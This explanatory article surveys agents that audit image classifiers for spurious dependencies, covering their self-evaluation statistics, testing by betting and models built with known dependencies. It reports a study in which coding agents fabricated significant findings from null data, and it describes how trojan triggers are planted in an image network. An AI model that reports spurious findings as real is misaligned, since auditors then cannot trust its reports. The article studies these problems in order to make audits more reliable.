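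SAIA's instructions also tell the agent to "reveal biases", and the required format has no option for reporting that it found none. An agent examining a model that doesn't rely substantially on any attribute would therefore be under some pressure to report a small or accidental difference as a bias, and would depend on self-evaluation to catch the mistake. MAIA did report uniform behaviour for one ImageNet class, flagpoles.

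Li and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar the agent's hypotheses were to one another. Hypotheses about the same subject model had an average similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.094 for the correct descriptions of all 130 test models, which cover many different objects and attributes. So the agent proposes different ideas rather than rewording one, though a varied list can still leave out the correct hypothesis.

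### A worked run on a tie detector

Suppose the subject model is a tie detector that gives higher scores when a man wears the tie, and the agent does not know this. The run and scores below are invented.

The agent first fetches the 15 exemplar photographs. Thirteen show men in suits in offices, with scores between 0.84 and 0.93. The agent lists three hypotheses: the detector gives higher scores to images of men, of offices or of suits. It cannot tell from the exemplars which is correct, because the three attributes nearly always appear together.

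To separate "man" from "office", the agent generates four pictures of a man wearing a tie in an office. It then edits them to get every combination of wearer and setting. The code below is a simplified version of what SAIA's agent might write:

```python
def edit(images, instruction):
    result, _ = tools.edit_images(images, [instruction] * len(images))
    return result[1::2]    # originals and edited pictures alternate

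man_office   = tools.text2image(["a man wearing a tie in an office"] * 4)
woman_office = edit(man_office,   "replace the man with a woman")
man_park     = edit(man_office,   "replace the office with a park")
woman_park   = edit(woman_office, "replace the office with a park")

for group in [man_office, woman_office, man_park, woman_park]:
    scores, pictures = system.call_classifier(group)
    for score, picture in zip(scores, pictures):
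        tools.display(picture, f"Score: {score}")
```

The code displays every picture, and the agent also sends them to the describer. For one of the women in an office, the describer reports an open collar and no tie. The detector gave this picture a score of 0.09. The target concept is missing, so the agent drops this picture along with the three other versions of the same scene. The average scores for the remaining three scenes are:

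| | Office | Park | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Woman | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | |

Replacing the man with a woman lowers the score by 0.31 in both settings, while replacing the office with a park lowers it by only 0.02. So the detector seems to rely on the wearer being a man and hardly at all on the office. Including the dropped picture would have distorted this result. If the man in that scene had also scored 0.88, the average for women in offices would have been 0.45, and the apparent effect in offices would have been 0.43 instead of 0.31.

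The agent next tests whether the classifier relies on suits by replacing each man's jacket with a plain shirt. The average falls only from 0.88 to 0.87, so the agent drops that hypothesis.

The results so far do not show whether men raise the score or women lower it, so the agent generates pictures of ties on hangers. These average 0.56, about the same as ties on women. The agent concludes that the detector's score rises when a man wears the tie.

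A fixed pipeline could have included the edits, but it would not have added the hangers in response to the earlier scores. The conclusion is still tentative because it rests on only three scenes, and because replacing a man with a woman also changes the hair, the build and perhaps the collar. The agent could test some of these changes separately, for example with pictures of long-haired men.

The agent also has to word its image prompts carefully. Li and colleagues noticed that their image generator almost always produced a man for the prompt "a person wearing a tie". An agent that used this prompt to compare offices with parks would get men in nearly every picture and might never discover that who wears the tie affects the classifier.

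### What a run costs

Li and colleagues ran SAIA using a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The image generator and editor take up most of that memory. The backbone runs on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers pay for each use. Each round of hypothesis testing followed by self-evaluation takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

Most runs stop after two to four rounds, so a typical run takes 20 to 80 minutes. If the cost is spread evenly over the rounds, a run costs about $0.60 to $1.20, which is cheap for a single target concept. But running the agent on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take two to eight weeks on one GPU and cost $600 to $1,200. An auditor with many classes could use a much faster fixed pipeline to find the suspicious ones, then run the agent only on those.

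### Later uses of the design

Cost also limits how many of a model's internal features an agent can examine. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) start with 8,192 unnamed features from an image model. They consider it impractical to run an agent on thousands of features, so they first select the ones needed for a particular task, which leaves 34 for a simple ten-class dataset and 447 for a dataset of skin lesions. An agent then names these.

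This agent is OpenMAIA, an open-source version of MAIA. Its backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B, is small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware without a charge for each call. OpenMAIA has newer image tools than MAIA and must give an answer after 25 rounds.

The instructions from Stammer and colleagues are more specific than SAIA's about how to test a hypothesis. They treat a label such as "dog" as a starting point and require the agent to find out what drives the response:

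- the shape or the texture
- the colour
- the whole object or one part of it
- the object or its background.

The agent can, for instance, recolour a picture and check whether the feature still responds. It must also explicitly rule out attributes that do not matter. A similar checklist could help an agent that audits a classifier, since SAIA's instructions have no category for the object's own colour and texture.

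Using a small backbone also involves compromises. The exemplar images do not fit in its context window, so the agent starts with a written summary of the top four. It has to discover any errors or omissions in the summary through its experiments. Its instructions also let it answer without any experiments if the exemplars seem decisive. They include repeated warnings that the dogs, cats and grass in the documentation's examples are not evidence, which suggests that these had appeared in its answers.

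In one example from Stammer and colleagues, the agent labelled a feature as a petrol-station nozzle or a car's fuel inlet, but several of the pictures that activated it seemed to show a chainsaw handle. Testing the feature on generated pictures of chainsaws without petrol pumps would have checked the label directly. The researchers recommend that a person check every label.

*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* applies the same loop to features inside language models such as Gemma-2. An agent proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them with specially written prompts instead of images.

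### A questioner trained to find failures

The agents described so far all use an existing language model guided by instructions. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to find failures in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. This model, the questioner, writes questions about a photograph. The target model answers them, and a larger model, the verifier, judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct.

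The questioner learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several sets of questions about a photograph, and training makes it more likely to write sets like those that earned an above-average reward. The reward for one question is

$$R = \lambda_1\,(d_{\text{meaning}} + d_{\text{wording}})\,V\,(1-C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1-V)$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 otherwise. A question earns a positive reward only if it is valid and the target gets it wrong. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the sizes of this reward and of the penalty for an invalid question.

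The other two terms reward variety. $d_{\text{meaning}}$ is larger when the question differs from earlier ones that the target got wrong on the same photograph. $d_{\text{wording}}$ equals $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of recorded questions that began with the same two words. If 99 recorded questions began with "How many", another question that began that way would have a $d_{\text{wording}}$ of 0.01.

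In the main test, the questioner and the target were copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model. The target wrongly answered 32.2% of the valid questions from an untrained questioner and 47.6% of those from a trained one. ConMe, an earlier method that relies on prompting, writes follow-up questions after seeing the target's first answers. It raised the error rate to 39.9%, about half the increase that training produced. A prompted questioner can therefore also benefit from seeing earlier answers, although ConMe's prompts differ in other ways.

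Without the two variety terms, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner kept using a few question types to exploit weaknesses it had already found. An audit that counted only failures would have ranked this questioner highest, though it revealed less about the target.

The failure rates are approximate because Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers in the final evaluation, and its judgements agreed with people's on 75% of a sample. The questions also became more complicated during training. One asks for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A small model may get such a question wrong because it misinterprets the question, even if it correctly recognises what is in the picture.

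This method does not measure reliance, because the questioner does not change the photographs. The questioner also gets no reward for finding a reliance that causes no errors, such as the vase detector's reliance on flowers. It writes questions, not explanations, so Jain and colleagues need a separate pipeline to sort the failures by the skills they involve. An agent like SAIA, by contrast, leaves a record of its hypotheses, code and scores that an auditor can read and rerun.

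Training also ties the questioner to one target and one collection of images, whereas a prompted agent can move to a new subject model without retraining. A stronger underlying model probably helps in both designs. Against a newer 8-billion-parameter target, a trained questioner with 3 billion parameters found failures with 29.4% of its valid questions, compared with 39.0% for one with 7 billion.

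## How does the agent check its conclusion, and how strong is that check?

After SAIA's agent settles on a description, SAIA tests it on new images in a second stage that Li and colleagues call self-reflection. Depending on the result, either the run stops or the agent goes back to experimenting.

### The self-reflection stage

Each check has four steps:

1. A separate instance of a language model reads the description and writes 20 image prompts. If the description is right, ten of the images should score high and ten low. All 20 prompts include the target concept.
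2. An image generator draws a picture for each prompt, and the subject model scores it.
3. SAIA compares the average scores of the two groups. If they are far enough apart, the run ends with this description.
4. If they are too close, the agent receives the 20 pictures with their prompts and scores, together with ten exemplars. It looks for what the high-scoring pictures share, writes new hypotheses and starts another round of experiments.

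A run has at most ten rounds. If no description has passed by then, SAIA returns the one that best fits the scores, which is usually the latest. Li and colleagues say they set the required gap empirically, but they give no number.

In one run, the agent concluded that a teddy bear detector gives higher scores to bears in "educational settings". The scores on the test pictures did not fit this conclusion. The highest went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent made "child interaction" its next hypothesis. The first conclusion could seem right at first because schools are full of children.

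The instructions for step 4 attribute the description to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more willing to abandon it. They also tell the agent to group all the high-scoring pictures together, regardless of set, so that unexpected high scores count as much as expected ones.

The check's main strength is that it uses new pictures. The agent may have tried dozens of ideas by this point, and almost any idea it settled on would pass a check on the same pictures that suggested it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that an agent is p-hacking if it tries many tests and reports the one that worked, and that typical systems keep no record of the discarded tests. New pictures largely remove this problem from the first check, but it returns when the agent fails a check and tries again.

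### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues measure the quality of a description with a predictiveness score, which also uses ten images predicted to score high and ten predicted to score low. A cut-off turns each measured score into "high" or "low", and the predictiveness score is the share of images for which the prediction was correct:

$$\text{predictiveness} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{20}$$

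The table shows how this might work for the description "teddy bears in educational settings score higher". The pictures and scores are invented, and the cut-off is 0.5.

| Predicted high | Score | Predicted low | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child hugging a bear at nursery school | 0.85 | Bear in a shop window | 0.22 |
| Child reading to a bear on a classroom carpet | 0.91 | Bear on a sofa | 0.18 |
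| Child holding a bear at a school desk | 0.93 | Bear on a car seat | 0.15 |
| Children passing a bear round the class | 0.84 | Bear on a park bench | 0.20 |
| Child showing a bear to the class | 0.90 | Bear in a cardboard box | 0.17 |
| Child bandaging a bear in the school sickroom | 0.79 | Bear on a hospital bed | 0.25 |
| Child lifting a bear off a school shelf | 0.72 | Bear beside a fireplace | 0.30 |
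| Child feeding a bear at playgroup | 0.86 | Child hugging a bear in bed | 0.82 |
| Bear in an empty classroom | 0.34 | Child carrying a bear through an airport | 0.77 |
| Bear on a teacher's desk | 0.42 | Child with a bear at a picnic | 0.69 |

Eight predictions in the first group and seven in the second are correct, so the predictiveness score is 15/20, or 0.75. The group averages are 0.76 and 0.38.

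The gap between averages can be large even when the predictiveness score is low. If every picture in the first group scored 0.95 and every picture in the second scored 0.60, the gap would be 0.35, almost as large as here. But all 20 pictures would count as high, so the predictiveness score would be only 0.5.

### Could a wrong description pass by luck?

Suppose an auditor accepts a description if at least 15 of the 20 predictions are correct. If the description has nothing to do with the scores, each prediction is like a coin toss, and the chance of 15 or more correct is

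$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.021$$

That is about 2%. But SAIA allows ten rounds, and the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.021)^{10} \approx 0.19$$

An agent that learned nothing from its experiments would therefore get a wrong description accepted in about 19% of full runs. Runs usually last two to four rounds, and the chance over that many rounds is 4 to 8%.

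A stricter pass mark would reduce this risk but would also reject more correct descriptions. The last column below assumes that a correct description has an 80% chance of predicting each image correctly.

| Pass mark | Wrong description passes in one round | Wrong description passes within ten rounds | Correct description passes in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 19% | 80% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 63% |
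| 17 of 20 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 41% |
| 29 of 40 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 91% |

Doubling the number of pictures to 40 makes the check better at both rejecting wrong descriptions and accepting correct ones, and adding 20 pictures takes few resources.

These figures assume, among other things, that an irrelevant description is as likely to be right about each picture as a coin toss. Because the two groups are equal in size, such a description would be right about half the time overall, even if the model scored most pictures high whatever they showed. If a model scored 90% of all pictures high, for example, the description would be right about nine times in the first group and once in the second, or ten times in total. The results would vary less than with coin tosses, so 2% is an upper limit.

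The calculation also treats the 20 results as independent, which they probably are not. One language model writes all the prompts and may repeat a pattern, such as putting every predicted-high scene in bright daylight. In the extreme case, where the ten pictures in each group always score alike, the check is equivalent to two coin tosses, and a wrong description would get a perfect score a quarter of the time.

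The rounds are not independent either, since the agent revises its description after seeing earlier results. This matters less, because as long as each round uses new pictures, the total risk cannot exceed ten times the risk of one round, or 21%.

SAIA's own rule is different. It compares averages and requires a gap of unknown size between them, so its true rate of false passes could be higher or lower than 2% per round.

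Research in other fields shows how often agents can report false findings. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this failed because the data had already influenced which analyses they counted. These agents chose and tested their findings on the same data, so SAIA's new pictures should protect it from the worst of this problem.

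Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on parts of the data to measure how much more often it picks an analysis when the result looks good. An auditor could use a simpler version for SAIA by running it many times on a fake subject model that gives a random score to any picture containing the target concept, and counting how often a description passes. Li and colleagues' 130 test models can't be used to measure how often a description passes when there is no reliance to find, because all of them have an injected reliance. At no more than $3 a run, 100 runs would cost at most $300, although they could take up to two weeks on one graphics card.

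### What a classroom brings with it

A wrong description can also pass the check because of confounding. A prompt that mentions a classroom tends to produce children, desks and a certain kind of lighting as well. If any of these raises the score, the classroom pictures will score higher even if the classroom itself has no effect.

In the invented table, a child is with the bear in eight of the ten school pictures and in three of the others. Sorting the pictures by both attributes gives these averages:

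| | School | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with the bear | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| No child | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Difference | 0.47 | 0.55 | |

The gap of 0.38 between the two groups came mostly from the children. The school adds only 0.09 when the child is present in both places, and 0.17 when the child is absent from both. Passing the check would therefore have supported "educational settings" as a predictor of high scores, but not as their cause.

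More pictures of the same kind would not help, since they would contain the same children. The description "a child is with the bear" would have predicted all 20 scores correctly. But the auditor would have thought of it only after seeing those scores, so the description needs its own test on new pictures.

Li and colleagues ask the prompt writer to test one suspected bias per image and vary everything else. This helps with alternatives that the description mentions, but the writer cannot separate the school from the child if nobody has suspected the child. The stage also doesn't check that each picture contains the target concept, so a picture predicted to score low would support the description even if it had no bear in it.

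In one of their own runs, Li and colleagues built a bench detector that gives high scores to benches that are wooden or on a beach. The agent instead concluded that the detector favours "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", probably because such benches are often made of wood.

With that detector, a description can also pass while leaving out half of the answer. If the agent had proposed "wooden benches", its predicted-low pictures might have shown metal benches in cities. Those would have scored low as predicted, and the run would have ended before the agent tried a metal bench on a beach. The check is better at catching a missing condition. If a detector needs benches to be both wooden and on a beach, wooden benches in other places score low, and the description "wooden benches" fails.

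The image generator can also confound a test. Li and colleagues ran SAIA on a tie detector that relies on men and changed "a person" in the image prompts to "a man" in a chosen share of cases and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the reliance at every share tested, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men because there were few women for comparison.

### Changing one thing in one picture

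A paired edit deals with confounding more directly. The auditor starts with the picture of a child holding a bear at a school desk, which scored 0.93, and edits it in two separate ways. Replacing the classroom with a living room lowers the score to 0.88, while replacing the child with a cushion lowers it to 0.40. Each edit leaves the bear, the light and most of the scene unchanged, so the child matters far more than the room, at least in this picture. Averaging such differences over many pictures gives the reliance defined in the first section.

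*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) used this method on a model that estimates age from a photograph. Adding glasses to people's faces raised the estimate by about seven years on average, and by eleven in one case.

SAIA's agent uses its editing tool only during its experiments. Self-evaluation generates a new image for every prompt, so even if the agent reached its description through careful edits, the final check cannot show whether the classifier responds to the school or the child. Using pairs of original and edited images in the final check too would fix this.

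Edits have a similar problem, because changing one attribute can change others. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an earlier method that made some women look older by adding dark patches to their chins, because age and beards are correlated in photographs of men. Another method, discussed in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), changed hair colour, gender and makeup in a single edit. Both methods search for edits that change a classifier's output, whereas SAIA's editor follows written instructions. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues' early attempts to shorten hair had similar side effects.

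People can check a sample of the edits. In *UNMASK* (2026), which edits sentences to test text classifiers, a reviewer read 100 edits that a language model had already approved. The edit removed the intended feature in 98 cases and kept the correct label in 94.

### Betting on pairs

Paired edits still leave the problem of luck over repeated tests. A method called testing by betting can limit it. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, used this method to test which concepts matter to an image classifier. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that an attribute makes no difference. After each observation, the wealth changes as follows:

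$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\,\kappa_t)$$

Here $K_t$ is the wealth after observation $t$, and $v_t$ is the share of wealth that the auditor stakes before seeing the result. The payoff $\kappa_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The game is fair if the average payoff is zero whenever the attribute makes no difference.

In a fair game the auditor's average wealth stays at 1, whatever the stakes and whenever the auditor stops. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability $p$, an auditor who stops there has an average wealth of at least $20p$. This average cannot exceed 1, so $p$ is at most 1/20. So when the attribute makes no difference, an auditor who declares that it matters once the wealth reaches 20 will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

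The auditor can check the wealth after every picture and stop at any point, which an ordinary significance test does not allow. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), an auditor who keeps checking the p-value as data come in is certain to find a "significant" result eventually, even if there is no effect.

Teneggi and Sulam calculate their payoffs from how strongly each concept is present in the model's internal representation of an image. Their rule also allows a simpler payoff that suits paired edits, which is 1 if the image with the attribute scores higher than its partner and −1 if it scores lower. If the auditor always stakes half its wealth, each win multiplies that wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it.

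Suppose the picture with the child scores higher in the first three pairs, lower in the fourth, and higher in the next seven. The wealth rises to 3.4, drops to 1.7, and reaches 28.8 after the eleventh pair. The auditor can stop there and conclude that the child raises the score. If the picture with the child had scored higher in every pair, eight pairs would have been enough.

The game is fair only if editing does not favour one side. If the auditor always starts with a picture of a child and edits the child out, only the pictures without a child are edited. An editor that slightly blurs every picture it changes would then produce a long winning streak even against a model that ignores children. To prevent this, the auditor can toss a coin before each pair to decide whether to edit a child out of a picture or into one.

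This bet depends only on which picture scores higher, so it would win as quickly with a consistent difference of 0.001 as with one of 0.5. The auditor should also report the average difference.

### Keeping count of revised descriptions

An auditor who tests several attributes needs a higher threshold. If $\delta$ is the acceptable share of false findings and there are $m$ attributes, Teneggi and Sulam require a wealth of $m/\delta$ for the first finding, $m/(2\delta)$ for the second, and so on down to $1/\delta$ for the last. With three attributes (child, desk and lighting) and a limit of 5%, the thresholds are 60, 30 and 20. The first finding would take at least 11 wins instead of eight.

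SAIA's agent cannot list its attributes in advance, because each failed check leads to new ones. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, study this situation and mention language model agents as one reason for their interest. The standard rule, which they improve on, accepts hypothesis $t$ if its wealth reaches $1/\alpha_t$, where

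$$\alpha_t = \delta\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1)$$

$R_{t-1}$ is the number of findings so far. The weights $\gamma_t$ divide the error allowance among the hypotheses, and the auditor fixes them in advance so that they sum to at most 1. The rule holds however the results depend on one another.

SAIA stops at its first success, so $R_{t-1}$ is always zero. With ten equal weights and a limit of 5%, a description would need a wealth of 200, which takes at least 14 wins in a row. Since most runs end early, the auditor could give half of the 5% to the first round. The first description would then need a wealth of only 40, which takes ten wins, but later ones would need more than 200. Either way, the chance that the run reports an attribute that makes no difference is at most 5%, if every round uses new pictures.

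Each description has to start with a wealth (accumulated evidence) of 1 because it is a new hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, POPPER, that carries evidence from one experiment to the next. It converts each p-value into a betting result, $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$, and multiplies the results together. A p-value of 1 halves the evidence, and one of 0.0088 multiplies it by 5.3. This works because all of POPPER's experiments test consequences of one fixed hypothesis. When SAIA's agent replaces "educational settings" with "child interaction", the hypothesis changes, so a large product would show only that the model relies on at least one of the attributes tested.

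POPPER also shows how much the guarantee depends on the agent. Huang and colleagues scrambled three datasets so that there was nothing to find, and set a 10% limit on false findings. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also SAIA's backbone, POPPER's false-finding rates were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. Fisher's method, a traditional way to combine p-values, gave 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%. But with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's rate rose to 78% on one dataset. The guarantee assumes that every experiment is a valid test of the hypothesis, and a weak agent does not reliably design or run such tests.

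A run in which no description passes is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between whether a model has weak spots and whether a particular auditor will find one. In their simulations, audits with a fixed sampling plan often passed models with a planted weakness because they searched badly. Similarly, ten failed rounds may mean that the model doesn't rely strongly on any attribute, or that the agent never thought of the right one. SAIA still returns its best description, and the best of ten irrelevant descriptions would predict about 13 of 20 images correctly by chance. An auditor who sees a predictiveness score of 0.65 therefore needs to know how many descriptions the agent tried and whether this one passed.

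## How are models with known dependencies built?

A description can pass SAIA's self-evaluation without naming the true cause, and a model like CLIP has no known answer to check it against, because its makers did not choose its dependencies. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on models with an injected reliance, a dependency they built in deliberately. They can then count how often a method finds the injected reliance and, if they also test models without one, how often it reports one that isn't there.

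Researchers can train a network on images in which some signal correlates with the correct label, like the watermark on the dog photographs, or they can write a program that combines existing detectors by a fixed rule. The trained network is more realistic, but the researchers have to find out after training what it has learned.

### Planting a signal in the training data

Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, is a standard example of planted data. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives the make-up of its training images:

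| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 73% | 4% |
| Waterbird | 1% | 22% |

A network that looked only at the background would classify 95% of these images correctly. But a model may not learn the correlation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes a planned test that used Waterbirds with three image models, DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP. The researchers dropped the test because the models did not seem to have learned the correlation, and they could not explain why. With the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues, too, the correlation in the data did not show up in the network's behaviour.

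A test on Waterbirds can also measure the dataset instead of the model. When Parent and colleagues ran SPELUNKA on the test images, it often extracted words such as "water", "ocean" and "trees", which they count as recovering the known correlation. But every picture in the dataset has a land or water background, so captions would contain these words even if the subject model ignored the background.

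In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues avoided both problems by first measuring what their networks had learned. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted three signals: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. Each signal marked a single class. For example, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children before puberty.

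Their measure, the spurious score, uses images that don't contain the signal and that the network does not assign to the marked class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{network answers } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{it does not answer } j \text{ without it})$$

Suppose a network assigns 200 hand X-rays to older age groups. The researchers paste the tag onto all of them, and the network now assigns 180 of them to the pre-puberty group. Its spurious score is 180/200, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

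The spurious score counts only changed answers, so a "normal" network may still rely slightly on the tag. The two thresholds also exclude networks that score between 0.1 and 0.85, which may well turn up in real audits and are probably harder to judge.

### What explanation methods missed

Adebayo and colleagues used these networks to test three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, the concept-based method TCAV, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They compared heatmaps using a similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1 and unrelated images a score close to 0.

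For a spurious network, the ideal heatmap of a tagged picture highlights only the tag. The actual heatmaps had a similarity to this ideal of 0.47 to 0.88, depending on the method and dataset. For normal networks, which ignored the tag, the similarity to the same ideal was 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog photographs, the simplest method matched the ideal slightly better for the normal networks (0.76) than for the spurious ones (0.71). Someone who relied on these heatmaps would have wrongly flagged many normal networks as spurious.

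TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them. If the user tested only medically relevant concepts, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the user knew what to look for, and TCAV also had trouble detecting it.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who didn't know about the possible spurious signals gave the network that relied on one a median rating of 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 without an explanation. After a warning about possible signals, only the people using TCAV rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

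*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) argues in reply that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. The team invented an ideal heatmap method, which always highlights what the network uses, and a random one, which produces only noise. One of Adebayo and colleagues' measures compares the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks on images without the signal, so a useful method should score low. The ideal method scored 0.991, barely below the random one's 0.996.

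Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to guess, from an explanation alone, whether the network behind it relies on the planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for the final test. The classifier guessed correctly 82% of the time from the ideal heatmaps and 51% from the random ones, compared with 50% for random guessing.

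With real heatmaps, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and about 99% or more on another. On the second, it succeeded even with images that had no signal and came from unmarked classes, where a person sees nothing unusual in the heatmap. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain information about hidden dependencies that people often cannot perceive.

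This doesn't help much when the signal is unknown. The classifier was trained on 140 networks, each labeled by whether it relied on the signal in question, and an auditor with such a collection would already know what to look for.

### Hidden triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans, which are triggers that make a network give a particular wrong answer. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and continued its training for two passes through the data, with a few altered images mixed in. There were 12 triggers, four of each kind:

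| Kind | Example | Altered images per trigger | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A pasted smiley makes the answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin makes the answer "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one class. For example, a strawberry patch made the network label a red wolf "goose", but was not supposed to affect other animals. To teach the network to respond only to that combination, the researchers also pasted strawberries onto pictures of other classes and left those labels unchanged. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would give little hint of the triggers.

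The researchers tested nine feature-synthesis methods. These generate a picture from scratch that pushes the network towards a chosen answer, so unlike heatmaps they don't require photographs that contain the trigger. A thousand people then used the pictures to try to pick the trigger from eight options, where random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best method, people were right less than half the time, and no method revealed the style triggers.

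Casper and colleagues point out that a trojan tends to be a very strong association, so dependencies in ordinary models may be harder to find. Choosing from eight options is also easier than writing a description, which SAIA's agent has to do. There were only 12 triggers, and the results may depend on which wrong options the researchers offered.

Trojans also differ from the kind of reliance these agents measure. A fork makes the trojaned network answer "cicada" when the picture has no cicada. SAIA's agent keeps the target concept in every test image, and adding a fork next to a real cicada may barely raise an already high score. An agent following such instructions could therefore miss a trojan even if its experiments were sound.

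### Composing a model from detectors

A composed model needs no training, so researchers can choose its dependencies directly. Schwettmann and colleagues built FIND's word functions this way. To create a function for "plants and botany", they instructed a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 for a related word and 0 for an unrelated one. The function's output is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

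where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the weights that Vicuna gives to the two answers. If it gave 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "0", the output would be 0.75.

They also checked whether Vicuna followed the instructions. For each of 140 concepts, people listed ten related words, which scored 0.85 on average, while ten words from other concepts' lists scored 0.08. The functions therefore match their descriptions well but not perfectly, so an agent that tries only a few words may get a misleading result.

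Rott Shaham and colleagues applied the idea to images and built 85 synthetic neurons. Each combines Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a written description, with SAM, which outlines them. A neuron returns Grounding DINO's confidence that its concept is in the picture. The neurons come in three kinds:

- Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes.
- Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments.
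- Conditional neurons respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

The researchers took the concepts from human-written descriptions of neurons in real vision models. They chose simple concepts and checked that the detectors could outline every one. Conditional neurons come closest to an injected reliance, with a dog, for example, as the target concept and a leash as the attribute. But they are an extreme case, because they respond only when both are present.

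### SAIA's scoring rule

Li and colleagues made the strength adjustable. Each of their test models has an object detector $O_t$ for the target concept and an attribute detector $A_i$ for the injected attribute. For an image $I$, the model's score is

$$C(I) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random score} & \text{if } O_t \text{ finds no object} \\ O_t(I) & \text{if } A_i \text{ finds the attribute} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O_t(I) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

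Here $\alpha$ is the reliance strength, between 0 and 1. If the object detector gives a vase 0.8 and the test model relies on flowers, the scores are:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Vase with flowers | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Vase without flowers | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Reliance | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The reliance is $\alpha$ times the detector's score, as long as the flowers don't affect the detector. When $\alpha$ is 0.9, a vase without flowers scores so low that the agent may have trouble telling it from a picture with no vase.

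The paper describes $\alpha$ inconsistently. Its main text says that the model multiplies the score by $\alpha$ when the attribute is missing, but also that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance. These statements conflict because multiplying by a higher $\alpha$ lowers the score less. A score of 0.8 drops to 0.72 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, but to 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The appendix labels $\alpha = 1.0$ "no discount", which fits multiplying by $\alpha$, but reports that accuracy falls as $\alpha$ rises, which fits the opposite reading. Multiplying by $1-\alpha$ instead would fit most of these statements and the description of 0.9 as "harsh" and 0.5 as "softer". Both readings give the same score at 0.5, so only the results for 0.9 depend on which one is used.

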